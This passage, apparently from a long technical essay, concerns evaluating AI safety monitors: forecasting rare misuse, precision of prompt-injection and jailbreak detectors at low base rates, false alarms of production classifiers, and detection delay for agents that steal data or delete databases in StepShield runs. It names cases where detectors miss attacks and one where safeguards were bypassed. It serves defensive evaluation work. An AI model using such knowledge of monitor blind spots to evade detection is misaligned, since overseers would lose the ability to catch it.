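Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among many more queries. For n queries, the forecast is the value of ψ at which the share equals 1/n.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The figure was 72% across all the sample sizes in their main misuse test. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating the chance of any harmful answer takes much more computation. The researchers also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt.

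The method did worse on real user prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used it on prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one case by a factor of more than 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum say a forecast is accurate only if the highest scores continue along a straight line and the test set includes the kinds of input that turn out to be most dangerous. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the inputs. A test set of 44 inputs usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A forecast based only on the common inputs cannot reliably predict the effect of the rare ones.

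Their remedy is to train the model until its risk scores follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments and made the worst failures less likely. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. They checked for this by sampling longer replies from a model trained to protect a password, and found no leaks. Their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, so the approach is untested on leading models.

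#### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives rare harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, *importance sampling*, estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

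Kaur says that the limits on null results would change if an adaptive method needed fewer than the usual 1/p tests. Importance sampling partly achieves this by sampling from an altered model that fails at a different rate. Needing 10 to 20 times fewer tests is valuable, but doesn't by itself show that the number needed grows more slowly than 1/p as failures become rarer. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model from a developer doesn't have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids altering the model by concentrating samples on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards harm, but it still needs the model's internal signals to identify those answers.

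Both methods estimate how often a model fails on given inputs, and small changes to an input can greatly change that rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The team's forecasts for unseen requests were accurate, but they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the simulated deployment. Forecasting failures on entirely new requests would probably be harder.

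#### A forecast checked after release

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, checked forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave against what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts had the direction of the change right 84% of the time.

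The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay unchanged from the previous release.

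This method relies on simulating many conversations rather than extrapolating, so a null result still can't rule out rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of never appearing in a simulation of one million. The forecasts also cover misbehaviour in general ChatGPT traffic, not how often determined attackers succeed.

Forecasting assumes that future attacks will resemble current ones, so it is most useful for security when many people draw on a stable pool of attacks, such as jailbreaks copied from public forums. An attacker who invents a new method breaks that assumption. The email agent's company could repeat each of its 500 attacks a hundred times to find those that occasionally work, then extrapolate to a larger number of similar attacks, but it would learn nothing about new ones.

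## How precise is a detector when attacks are rare?

When harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks, even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose the email agent's detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Each day it examines 10 hostile messages and 99,990 harmless ones. On average it flags 9.5 of the hostile messages and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. On a test suite with equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages, the same detector has a precision of about 99%.

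### Calculating precision from the base rate

Bayes' rule gives both results. If b is the base rate, attacks that raise an alarm make up recall × b of all inputs, and harmless inputs that raise an alarm make up FPR × (1 − b). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times b}{\text{recall}\times b+\text{FPR}\times(1-b)}$$

With recall at 95% and the false positive rate at 1%, precision depends on the base rate as follows:

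| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% (the email agent) | 0.9% |

Abbasi and colleagues found base rates of 16% or more in test sets. At any of those rates, this detector's precision would be above 94%, but that figure is almost useless for estimating its precision on the email agent's traffic.

The same rule in terms of odds makes it easier to see what would help:

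$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{FPR}}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The detector's recall is 95 times its false positive rate, but harmless messages outnumber attacks by 9,999 to one. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless messages.

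### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders. The *base-rate fallacy* is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson first gives a medical example in which a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

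*Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) reproduces for students a network calculation that assumes a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. If the detector flags all 20 of those records and 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, its precision is 66%. If recall falls to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the detector flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, precision is about 2% even with perfect recall.

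Axelsson counts ten records as one event, so that last case means about 100 false alarms a day. One security officer could in theory investigate them all, but Axelsson worried that an officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. Axelsson based this prediction on studies of people operating other kinds of equipment and called for more research. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the prediction, and Axelsson concluded from it that the main limit on intrusion detection is the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise attacks.

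### Where the numbers come from

Recall is measured on the attack suite, so it depends on the choice of attacker, as attack success rate does. It also counts alarms that come too late to prevent harm.

The false positive rate should be measured on the system's own harmless traffic, because the rate on other harmless text can be very different. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found that ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless business emails. But it flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service agents.

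The false positive rate can also vary by language. Rassul and Rashid found that the same detector flagged 2.1% of harmless prompts in English, 75.0% in Arabic and 97.5% in Kurdish. Its recall on Kurdish attacks was 97.6%, almost the same as its false positive rate, so an alarm on a Kurdish message provides practically no information about whether the message is an attack.

Once a detector is running, people can estimate its precision by reviewing a random sample of its alarms. If 5 of 500 reviewed alarms are real, the estimated precision is 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.43% to 2.32%. This method needs no assumption about the base rate, but the result applies only to the period reviewed. Before deployment, the evaluator has to project precision from recall, the false positive rate and an assumed base rate. Nobody knows the base rate in advance, so it makes sense to publish projections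 for several base rates.

### Missed attacks leave no trace in the alarms

Reviewing alarms can't show how many attacks the detector missed. Suppose the email agent's analyst confirms 9.5 real alarms a day. If recall on real attacks is 95%, as it was on the suite, attackers send 10 hostile messages a day. But if attackers use a technique the suite lacks and recall is only 19%, they send 50. In both cases the analyst sees the same number of alarms and the same precision.

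To tell the two cases apart, someone has to review messages that raised no alarm. With 19% recall, about 40 of the 99,000 such messages each day are hostile, and a random sample of 7,300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 95% recall, the same chance would require reviewing about 590,000 messages, or six days of traffic, so random sampling can reveal that a detector is failing badly but can't realistically confirm that it is good.

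Reviewers are more likely to find missed attacks if they oversample messages that scored just below the alarm threshold or that a different detector flagged. They then have to adjust their estimate for how likely they were to sample each attack they found. Oversampling works well for near misses but rarely finds attacks that every detector scores as completely harmless. The company could also send its own test attacks through the live system to check whether recall on known attacks is as high there as in the laboratory.

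### What 485 clean runs establish

Rassul and Rashid report that AgentShield, the trap-based detector, raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 0.79% for its false positive rate.

Suppose a company's agent carries out 100,000 tasks a day and attackers hijack it in 10 of them. AgentShield would catch about nine of the ten, based on its measured recall on successful attacks against GPT-4o-mini, the model used for the harmless runs. The 485 harmless runs are compatible with false positive rates of both zero and 0.79%. Precision would be 100% at the first rate but only about 1.1% at the second, because AgentShield would also raise 790 false alarms a day.

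The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the runs repeated the same 97 tasks five times. If each task either always or never triggers a false alarm, there are only 97 independent tests, and the interval's upper limit rises to 3.8%. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 different harmless tasks with no false alarm.

Part of the case for AgentShield rests on its design, not on statistics. Its fake tools should raise few false alarms because legitimate tasks don't need them. But in the main attack test on GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools fired only 15 times, while another layer fired 120 times. That layer checks whether recipients, account numbers and other values are on an approved list, so its false positive rate depends on how complete the list is. A company that writes to new customers every day could get many more false alarms than occurred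 in the benchmark.

### Moving the alarm threshold

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks, so precision usually rises as recall falls. The table shows four invented settings for the email agent's detector. Its last column gives *F1*, a common summary score, calculated on a test suite that is half attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

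| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Live precision | F1 on the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.97 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 0.89 |
| Highest | 50% | 0.005% | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.67 |

A developer who maximised F1 would choose the lowest threshold, where F1 is highest by a tiny margin, and get 5,000 false alarms a day. F1 includes precision, so it also depends on the base rate. At the second setting, the detector's F1 is 0.97 on the suite and 0.02 on live traffic.

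*Accuracy*, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, is even less useful when attacks are rare. At the second setting, the detector is 99.0% accurate on the email agent's traffic, but a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. The data in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), from a public challenge to attack an email assistant, have the same problem. Only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second fully succeeded, so a program could be more than 99% accurate by always predicting failure.

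### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

Some of the harmless inputs that are hardest to classify share words or structure with attacks, such as a security team's email explaining prompt injection. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on data that included 1,472 such prompts, 872 from public collections and the rest written for the benchmark. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the prompts from public collections.

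The researchers then tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained themselves. None reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while keeping the false positive rate on the public look-alikes at 10% or less. The lowest achievable false positive rates averaged 23% to 28%, depending on the detector. F1 was also a poor guide for choosing the threshold. Across five training runs of one model, F1 varied by only about 0.002, but the threshold that maximised it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

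Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of the false positive rate in ordinary traffic. That figure matters most for organisations whose normal work involves security.

Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. A developer who writes both the training and test examples could therefore easily overestimate the improvement.

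The number of suspicious words in a harmless prompt can also affect how often a detector flags it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. One detector, Granite, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Two others, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none, so false alarms on such prompts can be avoided. But NotInject has only about 340 prompts, too few to establish that a detector's false positive rate is much below 1%.

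### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A fairer way to compare detectors is to set each one's threshold so that all have the same low false positive rate, then measure recall. Liu did this for 15 detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. Liu obtained tool outputs that were certain to be harmless by replaying the correct sequence of tool calls for each benchmark task, with no attack and no language model.

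The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. The last three columns give recall at a 1% false positive rate on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
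|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's results depend heavily on its threshold. At the default setting, it catches nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections, but it also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test, including a message confirming that a password has changed. Adjusting the threshold to cut the false positive rate to 1% reduces recall to 2.1%.

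PIGuard scored 95.1% on BIPIA because its developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not on the attacks that Liu used for testing. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the training data that could be checked, but Horizon-Labs's developers had trained it on similar material, namely instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

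The detectors ranked fairly consistently by false positive rate across the two agent benchmarks, but not by recall. A company can therefore learn more about false alarms than about recall from someone else's test. Recall can vary widely between tests. Rassul and Rashid found that the same 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught only 1.1% of their English attacks, though they used different attacks and may have used a different threshold.

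A false positive rate of 1% is still much too high for the email agent. With a recall of 82.2%, its detector would catch about 8 attacks a day and raise 1,000 false alarms. Comparing detectors at a false positive rate of 0.01% would be more relevant, but it requires far more harmless data. Liu's main tests had 585 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, so a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate is based on about 6 false alarms for AgentDojo and 15 for τ-bench.

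The email agent's own traffic would supply 100,000 messages in a day, enough to set a threshold that allows 10 false alarms. The company should then measure the false positive rate on a different day's messages. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to score the detectors, which slightly overstates their performance.

### False alarms in production

Anthropic has published some of the few figures from real traffic. Its *constitutional classifiers* are detectors for jailbreaks, mainly attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

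*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 version flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month of real traffic.

The new design accounts for only part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation flagged just 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but human testers found serious weaknesses in them more often per attempt.

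The 0.05% includes correct alarms as well as false ones, so it sets an upper limit of about 0.05% on the false positive rate. Converting it to precision requires the base rate:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times b}{\text{share of inputs flagged}}$$

If 1 query in 10,000 were a real attack and the system caught every attack, 20% of its alarms would be real. If only 1 in 100,000 were a real attack, its precision would be 2%. Most alarms can therefore be false even when the system flags very few queries.

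The system keeps its flag rate low partly by using two stages. A first detector that needs little compute escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more, and the two scores together determine whether to block. If the first stage escalates every attack, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 550 among the escalated queries. This makes the second stage's task easier, but the system misses any attack that the first stage doesn't escalate.

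### Giving up precision on purpose

A developer may accept many false alarms when a missed attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

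Anthropic blocked even more broadly in biology, rejecting almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). About two months later, a retrained classifier with more detailed rules reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement includes no recall figures, so readers can't tell whether recall fell.

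Anthropic again chose a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, according to the September 2026 system card. The classifiers flagged practically all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic deliberately favored recall over precision, accepting that the classifiers will block some harmless use.

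The card defines false positives in terms of uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this could exclude harmless requests that fall within the deliberate margin, although the earlier announcement about Fable 5 called such blocks false positives. To measure blocks on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. The result depends on how that model classified the sessions and on whether users of the new model make similar requests.

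False alarms do less harm when the response to them is mild. On most interfaces, a blocked Fable 5 request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. Switching models in up to 5% of sessions is easier to accept than refusing requests in that many, because users still get an answer.

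The email agent could use the same approach: when a message is flagged, it could still draft a reply but need an employee's approval to send anything. Most of the 1,000 false alarms a day would then briefly delay the employee already handling the message, and the security analyst, who can review only a limited number of alarms, could concentrate on those with the highest scores.

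## How is time-to-detect measured when some attacks are never detected?

Recall counts an alarm even if it comes after the email agent has forwarded the confidential files, so evaluators also measure the delay. But mean time-to-detect leaves out undetected attacks, which can make a better detector look slower.

### When the clock starts and stops

In one invented incident, the email agent opens a hostile message at 9:00 and forwards a confidential file at 9:01. The detector raises an alarm at 9:04. At 9:12 the attacker uses a password from the file to steal money. A security analyst confirms the attack at 9:25 and cuts off the agent's access to email at 9:40. Depending on the start and stop chosen, the delay in minutes is:

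| Clock starts at | Alarm (9:04) | Human confirmation (9:25) | Containment (9:40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First malicious input (9:00) | 4 | 25 | 40 |
| First harmful action (9:01) | 3 | 24 | 39 |
| First loss (9:12) | −8 | 13 | 28 |

The negative number means the alarm came eight minutes before the loss, enough time to change the password if someone had read the alarm straight away. Measuring the time to containment, rather than to the alarm, tests the whole response and not just the detector. It includes how long alarms wait in the analyst's queue, so a detector with poor precision can lengthen the time to containment without affecting the time to the alarm.

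Some evaluators instead measure detection time relative to the harm. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks that build up over several turns of a conversation. It defines "detection lead" as the turn at which the model first gives a harmful response minus the turn at which the detector raises the alarm. A lead of zero is still in time, because the detector checks the user's message before the model answers. On the paper's main benchmark, five detectors that judge each turn separately had average leads between −0.59 and −0.07 turns, while the paper's own detector, which tracks the whole conversation, averaged 1.11. An average lead can hide failures, because an alarm three turns early in one conversation doesn't make up for an alarm one turn late in another.

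Detection lead rewards an alarm at any point before the harm, whereas StepShield, by Felicia and colleagues, gives no credit for an alarm before the agent deviates from its task. Each rule makes sense for its threat model, because the user in a multi-turn jailbreak has bad intentions from the first message, while the agent in a StepShield run does legitimate work until the violation begins.

Evaluators also need a rule for alarms that are already sounding when an attack starts. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for testing intrusion detectors on power grids, counts them as false alarms. Otherwise a detector that never stopped sounding would have a delay of zero on every attack. Alarms that start while the grid is recovering from an attack count neither for nor against the detector.

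### Seconds, steps or damage

Detection delay is best measured in agent steps when the defence is automatic and in seconds when a human responds. Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and the detector raises an alarm after three steps. If the alarm stops the agent automatically, the agent has taken only three actions. If an analyst takes ten minutes to respond, the agent takes another 300. A faster agent would still trigger the alarm after three steps, but it would take more actions before the analyst responded. It therefore makes sense to report the delay before the alarm in steps and the response time after it in seconds. Seconds also matter when harm continues without further action by the agent, such as after it posts a confidential file on a public web page.

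Shukla (2025) reports in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* that a new monitor cut the average detection delay from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds on simulated agents that drifted from their goals. An agent could take one action or dozens in the 6.7 seconds saved, depending on its speed.

A third option is to measure the damage directly. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) tests a detector for groups of agents that each look harmless but together explore a system for an attacker. It reports the exposure that has built up by the event that triggers the alarm and by the moment the alarm goes off. The second figure can be larger when the detector has a backlog of events to process. A test that replays stored logs and counts only events would miss this difference.

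### What happens to the average

Suppose evaluators launch ten attacks on a system and watch each one for 60 minutes. The detector catches six of them, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 8 minutes, and misses the other four. The mean time-to-detect for the six detected attacks is 5 minutes.

An improved detector catches the same six attacks at the same times, and also catches two of the missed ones after 40 minutes each. Its mean delay is 13.75 minutes, nearly three times the original detector's, even though it does no worse on any attack. The original detector's mean was lower because it left out the attacks that were hardest to catch.

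Keeping all ten attacks in the calculation fixes this. Statisticians call an observation *censored* when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. The delay for each missed attack is censored at 60 minutes, because it is longer than that and may be infinite. The evaluator can then plot the share of all attacks detected by each time. The two detectors' curves are identical up to 40 minutes, reaching 60% at 8 minutes. The improved detector's curve then rises to 80%.

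Several summary figures follow from the same data. The table assumes that each attack does its harm 6 minutes after it starts.

| Measure | Original detector | Improved detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, detected attacks only | 5 minutes | 13.75 minutes |
| Median delay, all attacks | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Share detected within 60 minutes | 60% | 80% |
| Mean time undetected, up to 60 minutes | 27 minutes | 23 minutes |
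| Share detected before harm | 40% | 40% |

The median works here because the detector catches more than half of the attacks, so the median doesn't depend on how long the undetected attacks would have taken to detect. If the detector caught only four of the ten, the evaluator could say only that the median exceeds 60 minutes.

The mean time undetected, which statisticians call a *restricted mean*, counts each missed attack as 60 minutes. It ranks the two detectors correctly but depends on how long the evaluators watch. With a 10-minute limit, both would score 7 minutes. *SwarmReconGuard* makes a similar correction for the bias in averaging over only detected attacks. It also reports exposure at the alarm or, if there is no alarm, at the end of the run.

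The share detected before harm is probably the most useful figure for prevention, and the improvement did not change it. The two extra alarms at 40 minutes would still help the company clean up and warn the people affected. Ten attacks are too few to establish much, since the 95% Wilson interval for the original detector's 60% runs from 31% to 83%.

A detector can be very fast on the cases it catches and still miss most cases. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a check on whether the result of a tool call has a form that the tool could have produced, using deliberately introduced faults rather than attacks. The check flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the start of the fault. But it caught only 46% of the runs with corrupted data, 44% of those in which the agent got stuck in a loop, and none with other kinds of fault. The average delay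 would make this check look nearly perfect because it leaves out the runs that the check missed.

### Attacks watched for different lengths of time

When every attack gets the same 60 minutes, the evaluator can simply count. Often some recordings stop earlier than others. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) handles this with the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends. At each time $t_i$ when the detector catches at least one attack, let $n_i$ be the number of attacks still undetected and under observation just beforehand, and $d_i$ the number caught at that moment. The estimated share still undetected at time t is

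$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose in the test of the original detector, the recording stopped after 6 minutes for two of the four missed attacks. The first four detections reduce the undetected share from 100% to 60%. At 8 minutes, the detector catches two of the four attacks still under observation, which halves the undetected share to 30%. The estimated share of attacks caught within 8 minutes is therefore 70%. Counting the two incomplete recordings as misses would give 60%, and dropping them would give 75%.

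The estimate is valid only if the recordings stopped for reasons unrelated to how easy the attacks were to detect. A test server crash usually meets this condition, but an attack ending after 6 minutes because the attacker has already stolen the files does not, and the evaluator should count that attack as a miss.

Differences in run length can also distort comparisons between detection rates. One of Dubey's monitors caught 57% of faults in an agent running on a Qwen model but only 38% in one running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the same false alarm budget. The Gemini runs had a median of 4 steps left after the fault began, versus 8 for the Qwen runs, so the monitor had less time to gather evidence. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how long the detector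 had after the fault began.

### StepShield: alarms within three steps

StepShield contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, some of which include a violation such as stealing data or deleting a database. Felicia and colleagues count steps from the start of each violation to define an *early intervention rate*:

$$\text{EIR}_3=\frac{\text{violations first flagged 0 to 3 steps after they begin}}{\text{runs with a violation that the detector flags at any step}}$$

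Three steps was chosen as roughly the time a person or an automatic switch needs to halt an agent. The denominator includes runs where the first alarm came before the violation, because the detector did flag those runs, even though the work it flagged was harmless.

The main test used 216 runs that were not used to develop the detectors, half of which contained a violation. The rule-based filter's early intervention rate was 0.23, compared with 0.24 for a detector that flagged every run at a random step. The filter also flagged 78% of the runs that contained no violation.

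The early intervention rate covers only the runs that a detector flags, so it has the same weakness as a mean over detected attacks. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all violations flagged in time:

| Detector | Recall | In time, of flagged runs | In time, of all violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 types of behavioural constraint | 24% | 8% | 2% |
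| Rules first, language model for unclear steps | 76% | 40% | 30% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 89% | 85% |

The correction can change which detector looks best. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the language model, the early intervention rate rises from 0.89 to 0.97, but recall falls from 95% to 88%. With either model, the detector therefore flags about 85% of all violations in time.

Felicia and colleagues also report the mean number of steps between the start of the violation and the alarm. For the text-matching rules, the mean is −5.0 because they raise alarms about harmless work before the violation begins, so it should not be read as five steps of warning. The language model's median is 0 because it usually flags the exact step at which the violation begins. Its mean is −0.4 because 7% of its alarms come too early.

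The test records only the first alarm in each run. This is reasonable if an alarm stops the agent, since a false alarm would end the run before any violation. If alarms only notify an analyst, the rules may have fired again at the right moment, and the early intervention rate would not show it.

The language model did worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. Its recall was 62% and its early intervention rate was 0.59, so it flagged about 37% of violations in time. Its false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 36.4%. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger set's harmless runs, which came from the same templates as the material used to develop the rules. That might explain the false alarms, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model missed more violations. Three security engineers who reviewed 100 runs had an early intervention rate of 0.92. The paper compares this with the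 model's 0.89, but according to its appendix the engineers were tested on the larger set, so 0.59 is probably the fairer comparison.

The three-step limit also affects the score. On the larger set, the language model scored 0.34 with a limit of one step and 0.91 with a limit of ten. Three steps may be soon enough to stop an agent that is slowly copying files, but not one that deletes a database in a single action.

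The runs are artificial. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote them after being told either to complete a task faithfully or to begin a specified violation at a specified step. Each violation therefore has a precise starting point, which real incidents often lack, but the text is cleaner than real logs. The runs are also short, at 3 to 20 steps. On the larger set, the language model's score fell from 0.71 on the shortest runs to 0.47 on the longest, and it could be lower still for agents that work for hours.

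### Faster alarms mean more false alarms

A detector can raise the alarm sooner if it needs less evidence, but harmless behaviour will then trigger it more often. The standard way to manage this trade-off is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. At each step t, the detector adds a suspicion score $x_t$ to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance k, which is set above the usual score for harmless steps. The total never falls below zero:

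$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. In this invented example, the allowance is 3 and the attack begins at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

With a limit of 5, the alarm comes at step 6, two steps after the attack begins, and with a limit of 8 it comes at step 8. A limit of 2 would have caused a false alarm at step 2. Looking at each score separately would not work here, because no step of the attack scores higher than the harmless step 2, and the attack stands out only because its scores stay high.

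There is also a theoretical limit on how fast any detector can be. Let γ be the average number of steps between false alarms, and D the average amount of evidence that each step of an attack provides. (Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data during an attack and the data before it.) For large γ, Lorden's bound says that

$$\text{average delay}\gtrsim\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of steps to the minimum delay. If each step provides 0.5 units of evidence, that number is about 4.6. Doubling the evidence per step would halve the minimum delay at any false alarm rate.

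Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. The problem is not an attack, but the detector faces the same task of noticing a change as soon as possible. Itkin measured the delay in tokens, the word fragments in which models write. The best detector combined CUSUM with a small neural network:

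| Average tokens between false alarms | Delay when detected | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 tokens | 19% |
| 100 | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| 200 | 13.3 tokens | 32% |

The delay grows when false alarms become rarer, as the theory predicts. The share detected also grows, probably because a detector with a low limit more often fires before the made-up passage begins and so never gives a valid alarm. The three delays are therefore averages over different sets of cases.

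The detector misses most cases at all three settings. With 100 tokens between false alarms, the leading detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they succeeded. Itkin counted each miss as the number of tokens left in the answer, which raised the average to 56 to 66 tokens. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens. Most of the advantage over a simple detector came from better scoring of individual tokens. Moving from a linear score to a more flexible one cut the delay from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5 tokens.

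The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 70% of faultless answers would contain at least one if false alarms were independent. To keep that share to 1%, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 12,000 tokens. By Lorden's bound, this would roughly double the minimum delay, and real detectors would probably miss even more cases.

Yan and colleagues found the same trade-off in jailbreak detection. When they removed CUSUM from their detector, it raised the alarm 1.49 turns before the harmful response instead of 1.11, but its false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Comparisons of detection speed should therefore include each detector's false positive rate, and ideally the rates should be equal.

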